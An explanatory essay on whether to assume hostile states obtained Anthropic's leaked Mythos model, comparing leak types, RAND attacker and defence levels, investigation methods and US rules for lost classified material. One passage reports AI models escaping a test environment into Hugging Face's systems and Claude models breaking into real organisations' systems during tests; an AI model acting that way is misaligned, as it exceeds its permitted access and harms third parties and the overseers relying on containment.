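# Whether to assume that a leaked AI model has reached hostile states

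## What can leak, and what it means to assume a state has it

In April 2026, members of a private Discord chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, had restricted to about forty organisations because of its ability to find security flaws in software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that if a chat group had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". Lindner inferred this without offering evidence of a Chinese intrusion, and defenders had to decide whether to act on his inference.

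When developers and governments learn that someone has obtained an AI model without the developer's permission, they have to decide whether to assume that hostile states have it. The cause may be theft, a mistake or an insider, but journalists tend to say only that the model "leaked". What a hostile state could gain, and whether the developer can still do anything about it, depends on which of four things leaked.

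### Weights, access, outputs and documents

| What got out | Can the developer cut it off? | Can it watch the use? | Do its safeguards stay in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a copy of the numbers that make up the trained model | No | No | No, the holder can train them away |
| Hosted access: use of the model on servers the developer controls | Yes, once it finds the account | Yes | Yes, unless the user gets round them |
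| Outputs: a stored collection of the model's answers | Only further collecting | Only while the collecting goes on | Not in another model trained on the answers |
| Documents about the model | No | No | Yes, since the model itself has not moved |

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The American research organisation RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they hold the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that generating a thousand tokens, about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the structure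 the weights fit into. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

Once a model's weights have been stolen, the developer has no control over the stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can also undo safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. By mid-2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recalled. Its examples came from Meta and the French developer Mistral. If the developer has published the weights, as with an open-weight model, no assumption is needed, because any state can download them.

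With hosted access, a user sends requests through an account or a programming interface and gets back only answers, while the weights stay where they are. The Discord group had this kind of access, through a contractor's systems. Cal-CSIC (2026), California's state cybersecurity centre, contrasted the group's access with a broad public leak and relayed Anthropic's report that the company had revoked it. A developer can log every request, refuse some of them and close the account, but these measures do little against an intruder no one has noticed. According to Tech Brew (2026), the group told Bloomberg that it got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. The Next Web reports that the group used the model regularly between then and 21 April, when Bloomberg published its report.

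An outsider who stores enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model with some of the same abilities, even after losing access to the original. This technique is called distillation. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A developer that spots such accounts can close them. It can also quietly send suspected collectors to a weaker model, one of the responses that three American security agencies recommended in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Neither measure removes the answers a collector has already stored. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and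 colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attack by the strongest states, therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

Documents about a model may reveal little more than that it exists. Fortune learned of Mythos after a security lapse exposed details of it in a public database. Other documents describe training methods, and the harm from leaking those is harder to judge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen methods with stolen weights. Stolen weights can be used at once, while a stolen method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, but can help them with every model they build. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen the technique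 before its inventors published it would have gained no new model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

### A rule for planning

A presumption of adversary access is a decision to plan as if a state adversary (a hostile government or a group working for it) has the model. Planners can adopt this presumption without concluding that the adversary has the model, or even thinking it probable.

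Security engineers routinely make this kind of assumption. RAND advises those defending against organised criminals and insiders that "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". An engineer who follows this advice adds a second layer of defence without claiming that any particular gang has a secret way in.

The presumption is a choice about how to act, so a government can adopt it for one decision and not for another. Suppose a hospital rushes to install security updates on the assumption that China can use Mythos. If the assumption is wrong, the hospital has spent money and had some downtime, but it has still closed holes that ordinary criminals might have used. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the Mythos preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities, and those repairs were worth making regardless of who else had the model.

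Accusing China of having taken Mythos would be different from assuming it has, because a false accusation does damage that no gain in safety makes up for. The American government's accusations over distillation give some idea of what evidence it thinks it needs before accusing anyone. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that the government had "information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China", according to TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. Headline writers shortened this to an accusation against China itself, as in Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*.

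The agencies behind the September advisory (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) went further and named six companies. They wrote only that the Chinese government likely knew, not that it gave the orders. Beijing called the accusations unfounded the next day, with talks between presidents Trump and Xi planned for later that month, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, raised the prospect of sanctions. Patching a server early does not risk a diplomatic dispute of that size.

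Planning can also begin before anyone knows who the thief is. Intruders accessed datasets and partly built models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, in a breach that the company reported in early October 2026. A second attack followed that month, and investigators had not identified the people behind it, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Even so, a customer could sensibly assume that a hostile state had its partly built model, and act on that assumption.

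The danger is that people repeat an assumption until they mistake it for knowledge. Lindner's remark is defensible on little evidence as advice to hurry, but he did not give the evidence needed to support it as a claim about what China has done.

### RAND's attackers and defences

Whether a state could have got in depends partly on the defences, and RAND's 2024 study provides the usual terms for comparing them with attackers. RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attacks with the same number, so SL3 should stop an OC3 attack. The headcounts and budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

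| Level | Attacker (OC) | Plain example | Defence (SL), with one typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security training, several days, $1,000, no prior access | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of sites | Likely stops amateurs: a second check at login besides the password |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, own tools | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target | Likely stops most opportunists: weights on servers only, never on laptops |
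| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled researcher | Likely stops criminal groups and insiders: staff use the weights through software that hinders copying |
| 4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year, $10 million, state resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency | Likely stops most such operations: hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
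| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state puts first | Might plausibly stop most of them: weights on a fully isolated network |

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2024 it judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, the highest security level on its scale.

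The scale grades attackers by their means, regardless of whom they work for. RAND puts a ten-person gang and a single employee in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with installing a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. A member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he often communicated, had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If the charge is true, this was an insider's operation and belongs in OC3 whether or not it had a foreign sponsor.

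The definitions are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them in 2026 and extend the levels to research methods, so that a laboratory might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Thiergart and colleagues design their draft standard to defend against RAND's OC5 attacker, and want leading laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do have held up less well. Its experts scored how feasible each method of attack was in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might change substantially. Lindner argues that AI tools let people with modest technical skills do things that used to be too hard for them or take too long. If he is right, a lone attacker with $1,000 can now do more than RAND estimated.

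It is also hard to tell which security level a given laboratory meets. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that this was her own view and that their actual levels were not public. Even if a laboratory's defences were fully known, experts might disagree about which attacks those defences would withstand. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

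### What a leak to an amateur shows

In RAND's scheme, each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. If a hobbyist got in, a state could have used the same route, so Lindner is right on that point. Another reason he thought a leak was inevitable was that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and an attacker could have got in through any of them.

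The methods open to the weakest attackers, classed as OC1, work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as feasible even for this group, and the study attributes this to human and process failures. If an amateur succeeds, the developer learns that it left something open, but not whether a state also got in. To learn that, the developer would have to find out whether the state was looking there and whether it arrived before the gap closed.

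States had reasons to try to gain access to AI models long before any chat group did. CNN reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts model weights among the high-value targets for espionage. An agency with OC5 resources might take a model from a laboratory that no amateur has entered, or might have had a better way into Anthropic than the one the chat group found by chance.

A developer that searches its logs and finds traces only of an amateur intruder has learned little about whether a state also has the model. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

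The Discord group was also amateur only in a loose sense. RAND's OC1 attacker starts with no access to the organisation, but one member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, which brings the group closer to the insiders of OC3. The group had hosted access, so its success exposed a weakness in the vendor environment, the systems through which contractors reach the model, but is much weaker evidence about the defences around the weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems.

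## Establishing what the unauthorised party obtained

Nobody can judge whether a hostile state has a model without knowing what the first intruder got. An investigator can work through six questions in order. The first is what leaked, because nobody can end a thief's access to a copy of the weights, so the last question matters only for other kinds of leak. The question of how the intruder got in comes before the question about logs because the investigator needs that answer to know which records to read.

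| Question | Answer that raises the chance or cost of state access | Answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder obtain? | A copy of the weights | An account the developer can close |
| By what path? | A flaw that any skilled outsider could find | One person's legitimate permission |
| From when to when? | Months, or from an unknown date | Hours, with both ends known |
| Who else could have used the path? | Anyone holding data that criminals had already stolen | A few people whom investigators can interview |
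| What would the logs have shown? | Very little, because users shared accounts or the developer kept no records | Every request, tied to one person |
| Has the access ended? | The developer closed one account and left the route open | The developer closed the route and looked for other users |

### How the Mythos access became public

The public first heard of the April access on the evening of 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. According to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), that person feared reprisal and supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. Weatherbed (2026), in *Anthropic’s most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands*, identified the source as a member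 of the group who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

Most of what the public knows about the group's conduct comes from a participant who had a strong incentive to make it sound harmless. The demonstration a reporter watched is good evidence that the group could use Mythos that day, but it is no evidence of what the group did or didn't do on other days.

At first, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor environment, as Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed. A week later, Cal-CSIC wrote that Anthropic had reported revoking the access, which amounts to confirming that the intrusion was real. Neither statement confirms when the intrusion began, how many people were involved, how stolen data helped them or how they used the model. Those details all come from Bloomberg's reporting.

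### What the group had and how it got in

The group had hosted access, and none of the detailed accounts describes anyone copying the weights. According to Bloomberg, the group worked out where online to reach the model and then used it there. Headlines about a "leaked" model obscure the difference between using a model and copying it, and so does the often repeated detail that the group guessed the model's location. For example, a commenter under the Bloomberg extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* imagined somebody watching Anthropic's servers and downloading Mythos the moment it appeared.

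To gain access, the group needed one member's permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, which came through a company for which that person had done contract work. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. The group also needed to know the format Anthropic had used for the locations of earlier models. The source said that a breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several leading AI developers, had revealed those details. The group uses its Discord channel to look for news of unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left public.

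The permission was probably harder to get than the location. A stranger who guessed the location correctly would presumably still have needed an account that the system accepted, which makes it less likely that many outsiders got in. This is less reassuring about states, because an intelligence service can recruit a contractor or steal one's login instead of relying on chance to find a curious one.

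According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models and sent Mythos no requests related to cybersecurity. It gave the model tasks such as building simple websites to try to avoid detection. If that is true, the group gained little of what made Mythos dangerous, and it knew that it should not have had access. But only records of the requests could confirm what it asked for. A spy who wanted Mythos for its hacking skills would have found it harder to hide this way, since they would eventually have had to send requests about hacking.

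The source also claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* cautioned that no confirmed evidence supported this. An investigator would still want to settle the claim early, because if it is true, more than one model leaked and the weakness was not specific to Mythos.

### From when to when

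The access reportedly began on 7 April, but some later accounts have the dates wrong. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) placed both the launch and the access on 10 April, and Cal-CSIC dated the preview's release to 14 April. An investigator who pulled logs only from 14 April onward would miss the first week of the intrusion, which was half of the time that passed before Bloomberg published.

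It is less certain when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. Cal-CSIC's bulletin of 28 April reports that access was revoked but gives no date. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group reportedly had two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut the group off, which would put the revocation at about the time of Bloomberg's story. On these accounts, the access lasted roughly two to three weeks.

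Those dates cover only one group's access, and the route may have been open for longer than the group used it. Outsiders learned from the announcement on 7 April that Mythos was available, but the model may already have been running on servers that contractors could reach. If the group really had found other unreleased models in the same way, the route was probably open before Mythos came out. To judge whether a state got in, an investigator needs to know when the route was open, but public accounts give only the dates of the group's access.

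### Who else could have taken the same route

Other people certainly had the Mercor data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the theft to a hacking group called Lapsus$, which targeted Mercor and allegedly took around four terabytes. The group got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group, TeamPCP, had already compromised. So at least one criminal group probably had the clue before the Discord users used it, and anyone Lapsus$ gave the files to could have had it too. A state could have obtained the same files from the thieves or taken them from Mercor itself, but whether any state did so is unknown.

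It is harder to find out how many people had the necessary permissions. An investigator would count the accounts at the contractor in question, add those with similar rights at other contractors, and then check which of them could have reached Mythos. Anthropic could do this count, but outsiders cannot because they do not know which company the contractor was. The thousands of people at approved companies whom Lindner worried about would have had authorised access, so an investigator has to count them separately.

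Even the size of the known group is unclear. Bloomberg reported a handful of users. Cal-CSIC, drawing on press reports, counted three individuals, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the contractor had given colleagues access to the model. If one member could let others in, the investigator has to ask each member who else they let in and judge how far to believe the answers.

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one person familiar with the matter, the White House had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed it. It was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation was involved or how it had got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks with the company about the restrictions.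 The report does not connect the suspected access to the gap that the Discord group used, and a China-linked group could have come through an approved company, a different contractor or a route that nobody has described.

### What "no evidence" is worth

Anthropic said in April that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected, or that the reported activity had gone beyond the vendor environment. That statement covers how far the known intrusion spread, but not whether other people had also been using the model inside the vendor environment, which is what someone worried about a hostile state most needs to know.

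Several outlets exaggerated the statement enough to change its meaning. Futurism reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos. Infobae's *La IA más potente y peligrosa de Anthropic bajo revisión* (2026) went a little further, reporting that Anthropic insisted there was no definitive proof the access had taken place. A reader of either would have concluded that the story might be false, but a few days later Anthropic reported revoking the access.

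Even in its exact form, a statement of this kind is only as good as the search behind it. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a second intruder used the route, and let d be the chance that a search of the records would reveal such an intruder. If the search turns up nothing (and assuming it raises no false alarms), the chance that a second intruder was there falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

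If p is 20 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the records would reveal the intruder 95 times in 100 (d = 0.95), a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the records would reveal the intruder only 10 times in 100, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. The developer can truthfully say "we have no evidence" in both cases. If nobody has searched, d is zero and the chance is still 20 per cent.

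A review that Anthropic carried out in July 2026, on a different matter, comes close to the good case, in which investigators have complete logs. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour by Claude. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reading transcripts two days after the disclosure. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six, making up three incidents, in which a model had got into the systems of real organisations.

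Finding nothing would have been informative because the records existed, the reviewers knew what they were looking for, and they searched a defined set of runs. The size of the search also mattered. Someone who checked a thousand of those runs at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of seeing none of the six, and could then have truthfully reported no evidence of a problem.

The same review also shows the risk of trusting records merely because they exist. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. A week earlier, Anthropic could presumably have said that it had no evidence of its models breaking into anyone's systems, even though it had stored transcripts that proved otherwise. In September the company revealed a fourth incident (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Unless that incident happened after the July review, the search of more than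 140,000 runs had either missed it or left it out.

Suppose twenty evaluators at a contractor share one login and connect through the same office network, and the developer logs every request. If one evaluator gives the password to a friend, or a foreign intelligence service copies it from a laptop, the log will also contain the intruder's requests. They will appear under the same account name, and perhaps the same network address, among thousands of legitimate requests. An investigator can look for requests at odd hours or on odd subjects, but an intruder who avoids both will look like another evaluator. Even though the log is complete, d is still low because no entry can be tied to a person.

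The public does not know how the accounts worked in the Mythos case, but from the known facts it falls somewhere between these two. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out that Anthropic can "log and track model use", according to AIChief, so some records probably existed. But the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's systems, and to that extent the requests would have looked legitimate. Anthropic could fairly easily have listed every account that sent a request to Mythos and struck out those it had approved for the model. This check should catch anyone who repeated the group's trick with another contractor's account, but it would miss a spy using an approved company's login.

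According to Cal-CSIC's bulletin, Anthropic also reported "no other access control concerns". This is fairly strong evidence against other intruders on the contractor route if the company had first run a check like that one, but weak evidence if it meant only that no alarm had gone off. In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests but does not prove that it learned of the group from a journalist. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use and could also have missed a second, equally careful intruder.

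Some records may never exist. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep what customers send or what the model answers. Companies with secrets have good reason to want this, but an investigator who arrives a month later cannot read requests that nobody stored and has to rely on whatever the monitor flagged at the time. The monitor might well not have flagged people building simple websites.

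### Whether the access has ended

Anthropic has apparently revoked this group's access, according to the company's account as relayed by Cal-CSIC. The effect depends on how it did so. Disabling the contractor's account would have shut out the people who relied on it, but not anyone else with a similar account and the same knowledge of where Anthropic puts its models. Changing those locations, or checking whether each account was authorised to use each model, would have shut out the others too. The bulletin does not specify which of these Anthropic did, or whether the revocation covered the other unreleased models that the group claimed to have.

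Former users still have whatever they saved, which includes at least the screenshots and presumably some websites. A state would need far more to distil Mythos, since the distillation campaigns that Anthropic has alleged ran to millions of exchanges. A handful of people typing requests for two or three weeks could not have collected that many. They could have collected more with an automated script, but that much traffic ought to show up even in poor logs, so an investigator can check for it by counting requests, without identifying who sent them.

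## How governments treat secrets that may have been lost

An investigation like the one into Mythos can easily end without anyone knowing who else got in. Officials who guard classified information have faced this problem for decades, and their written rules let them act even when they don't know who obtained the information. The American rules do not bind a private AI laboratory whose model the government has not classified, so they apply to a leaked model only by analogy, and the analogy fits some kinds of leak better than others.

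### Reporting on suspicion

A federal regulation in the eCFR requires anyone who knows that classified information "has been or may have been lost" to report it immediately. The Department of Defense's manual on protecting classified information (2022) extends this duty to contractors, and a department checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025) repeats it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports* section requires nuclear licence holders to report a suspected theft of classified information within one hour.

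The U.S. Code's *Notice and damage assessment with respect to significant unauthorized disclosure or compromise*, enacted in December 2023, also gives the Director of National Intelligence seven days to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a significant compromise, actual or potential.

None of these rules lets a person wait for proof. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000), an instruction on protecting codes and encryption equipment, tells staff not to "delay reporting simply to gather more information". Under a similar rule, a contractor who saw a colleague share access to a restricted AI model with friends would have to report it at once, without first finding out what the friends had done with it.

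### When a loss counts as a compromise

The Department of Defense distinguishes a loss, when nobody can find or account for something secret, from a compromise, when someone without permission learns it. After either, an official holds an inquiry into whether unauthorised people "had, or could have had, access". The official normally decides this from the facts, but in a few situations the department presumes the answer. Staff must treat information as "subjected to compromise", even without evidence that an unauthorised person read it, if it has passed through a foreign postal system, if damage to its container has exposed it, or if someone has sent it over an unapproved line.

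The rules for cryptographic keys, the secret values that unlock encrypted messages, go further in presuming compromise. The Air Force's instruction implements NSTISSI 4003, a national instruction issued by the body now called the Committee on National Security Systems. The Air Force text is old, but the 2022 Department of Defense manual still refers officials to the national instruction when they lose cryptographic material.

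An evaluator following the Air Force instruction chooses between three verdicts. "Compromise" means that the material is irretrievably lost, or that the evidence clearly proves an unauthorised person could access it. "No compromise" requires clear proof of the opposite. If there is no clear proof either way, the verdict is "compromise cannot be ruled out". A lack of evidence of theft is therefore not enough for a verdict of "no compromise". The instruction also specifies the verdict for some common cases.

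| What officials know about a key | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It is missing | Compromise |
| Staff believe they destroyed it but have no record of doing so | Compromise |
| It went missing and turned up again, and nobody can show that it stayed secure | Compromise |
| An unauthorised person had access to it | Compromise |
| Someone who had access to it is absent without permission, with no sign of theft or defection | Compromise cannot be ruled out |

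"Access" here means having "the capability and opportunity to gain detailed knowledge" of the material, even if the person never looks at it. Visitors under escort do not have access, nor do people who are kept from learning the details by a physical barrier.

The Discord case easily meets this definition for hosted access to Mythos, since the group's members used the model. If Mythos had been a key, an evaluator would have recorded a compromise as soon as Anthropic confirmed the access, regardless of whether the group had asked for websites or for ways to break into banks. The evaluator would have had to consider the weights separately.

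The verdict covers only whether some unauthorised person got the material, not whether a hostile state did. This hardly matters for keys, because replacing a key shuts out anyone who has the old one. Lindner's inference about China went further. His defenders could fairly cite government practice for treating the model as compromised, but the rules contain no presumption that material taken by an unknown person will reach China.

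### Acting before the verdict

The Air Force instruction calls judging an incident and recovering from it "two separate, distinct actions". The official in charge of a set of keys can replace them based on the first report, and the evaluator can still find later that there was no compromise. Officials can also leave keys in place after a finding of compromise if they judge replacement unwarranted or infeasible. They can keep using a compromised system for essential messages if they have no suitable alternative.

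An evaluator has 24 hours to reach a verdict, or at least respond, when the keys are in use or due to come into use within 15 days. The same limit applies to espionage and unauthorised copying. The limit is 48 hours for keys due to come into use later and for keys no longer in use.

Officials have similar freedom with other secrets. Once an inquiry finds a compromise, the authority that classified the information has 72 hours to say whether it should stay secret. The authority can start countermeasures before finishing that review, for example by changing a plan or redesigning part of a weapon. It must also consider what the countermeasures would cost, how likely they are to work, and what effect the loss would have if nobody acted.

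In the Mythos case, this approach would have let Anthropic suspend every contractor's access on the day it heard of the intrusion and announce a month later that no state had got in, without contradicting itself. The Department of Defense also gives the question of who was responsible to different people, so security officers can take protective measures without accusing anyone. If they suspect a foreign intelligence service, they must report it to counterintelligence at once and can continue their own inquiry only in coordination with it.

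### What a damage assessment contains

A damage assessment is a longer study of what a compromise has done or could do. American intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them. It dates from June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The assessors must establish:

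- what got out, how it happened and how long the exposure lasted
- the actual or potential damage to national security
- any foreign involvement
- the weaknesses that made the compromise possible
- how likely the material is to spread further, including to hostile countries, and what would follow if it did
- where more damage may occur if nobody acts, and how to prevent a repeat

These rules come closest to addressing a leaked AI model where they cover the likelihood of further spread. If a chat group had the model, assessors would have to estimate the chance that a hostile state would get it too, and the directive gives them no presumption to use instead.

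A Department of Defense assessment also covers the effects on military operations and the dollar cost of restoring security or replacing whatever is "thoroughly compromised". The department aims to finish within six months. The White House restricted Mythos about two months after the Discord group reportedly got in, so a six-month assessment could have arrived months after the decision it was meant to inform. Officials can act before an assessment is finished, partly because assessments take so long.

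The rules differ on whether suspicion is enough to start a damage assessment. The ODNI directive requires one for any actual or suspected compromise that may harm national security. The U.S. Code sets a seven-day deadline for starting one, but only for an actual compromise. For a potential compromise, Congress gets a summary of the facts and a first appraisal of the possible damage. Once an assessment has begun, the Director must brief the congressional committees within 30 days and every 90 days after that. An agency that wants to avoid this scrutiny has some reason to keep calling a compromise "potential".

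### The aircraft on Hainan

A U.S. Air Force instruction requires a unit to report certain details when an aircraft carrying cryptographic material crashes. These include whether the plane came down in hostile territory, whether it stayed largely intact, who secured the area and how soon, and what probably happened to anything nobody recovered. If the material sank, the unit must estimate the depth of the water and the chance that an unfriendly country could salvage it. These details show what an adversary could have reached, which is usually all anyone can find out.

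On 1 April 2001, less than four months after the Air Force issued that instruction, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The plane's 24 crew members destroyed or threw out some of the secret material on board but ran out of time to get rid of the rest. China held them for 11 days and kept the aircraft until July, when it sent the plane back in pieces.

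The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, assessed the damage that summer in a classified report that The Intercept published in 2017. The crew had left behind cryptographic keys, manuals on intercepting signals and the names of NSA employees. A Navy report that became public in 2003 judged it highly probable that China had compromised the undestroyed material.

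The Navy based that judgement on what the crew had left on the plane and on China having held the plane for three months. It had not seen inside a Chinese laboratory. Under the rules for keys, those two facts would have been enough to declare a compromise, because China had both the capability and the opportunity to examine what the crew had left.

The EP-3 is a good precedent for presuming that a state will study any secrets it holds, but a poor one for presuming that a state will obtain secrets held by someone else, since everyone knew who had the aircraft. The closest equivalent with AI would be a hostile government seizing a data centre whose servers held a model's weights. The developer could then assume that the government had the model, even without ever seeing anyone run it.

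### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. The public still does not know who the group was or how it got the tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer across a network.

The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA, after learning of the theft, had warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The possibility that someone might use the tool was enough to justify the warning, even if the NSA did not know which country had it. But the patch came about seven months after the Shadow Brokers' first release, and it is not clear from the public record when the NSA knew that EternalBlue was among the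 stolen tools.

At least two states used EternalBlue after the Shadow Brokers published it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, an attack in May 2017 that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. They blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which struck Ukraine the following month and spread around the world. Microsoft had released a fix weeks before both attacks, but many computer owners had not installed it.

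In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had been using some of the NSA's methods before the leak. Other researchers have linked Buckeye to Chinese intelligence. In March 2016 the group had used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool for keeping control of a computer after breaking in. That was five months before the Shadow Brokers' first release and about a year before they published DoublePulsar itself.

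Buckeye's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers published. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely watched an NSA attack on a network and built its own tool from captured traffic, though the company could not rule out theft. If Symantec was right, Buckeye never needed a copy of the NSA's files, just as distillation needs no copy of the original model.

In August 2016 a China-linked group already had some of the NSA's methods, but probably for a reason unconnected with the Shadow Brokers, so the leak was weak evidence that the group had them. As far as anyone has shown, North Korea and Russia used EternalBlue only after it was publicly available to download. No state is confirmed to have got the tools from the thieves before publication, though some observers suspected that the Shadow Brokers were themselves working for a state.

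That gap is not very reassuring, because Symantec's finding about Buckeye took three years to become public. If a state had bought the tools from the thieves in 2016 and used them carefully, there might still be no public evidence of it.

### Keys, flaws and passwords compared with models

The rules for lost keys can require officials to presume that an enemy has them because the remedy is simple. Officials issue new keys, and an enemy with the old ones can still read earlier messages it recorded but no new ones. Losing control of hosted access to an AI model is similar, because the developer can stop further use but cannot recover answers already saved.

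A software flaw takes longer to deal with, because every owner of an affected computer has to install the patch. The WannaCry attack succeeded two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. An intelligence agency whose hacking tool is stolen can at least warn the software maker, which gives owners a chance to protect their computers against the tool.

Copied weights have no such remedy, because they keep working for whoever has them. Defenders can still make them less useful for particular purposes. Mozilla repaired browser flaws with the help of Mythos, for example, and a thief with the same model can no longer use those flaws against people who have updated their browsers. The repairs do not stop a state from using the model to write propaganda or help its own engineers.

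The closest case to a leaked model in the Department of Defense manual is a compromised plan or weapon design. The owner cannot undo what an enemy has learned, so the manual suggests changing the plan or the system. It also allows officials to declassify information if an incident has exposed it so badly that further protection is "unrealistic or inadvisable". Declassification might suit weights that anyone can download. But if only one criminal group has them, giving up on secrecy would give the model to every state the group had not yet sold it to.

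The event that triggers these rules also fits AI models badly. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a loss begins when someone cannot find or account for an object. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. A laboratory would instead have to act on signs that someone had read or copied the weights without permission. The Air Force instruction puts unauthorised copying in its most urgent category, and doing the same would be a sensible starting point for a laboratory writing its own rule.

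The broad definition of access causes the opposite problem. A key is kept in a safe that only a short list of people may open, but thousands of employees and contractors may be able to reach a hosted model, and some may have permissions nobody meant to give them. Under the Air Force definition, each of them who had the means and the chance to use the model improperly would count as having had access, even if they never tried. A laboratory with loose controls would then have to record a compromise almost every day, and its staff would soon stop taking the word seriously.

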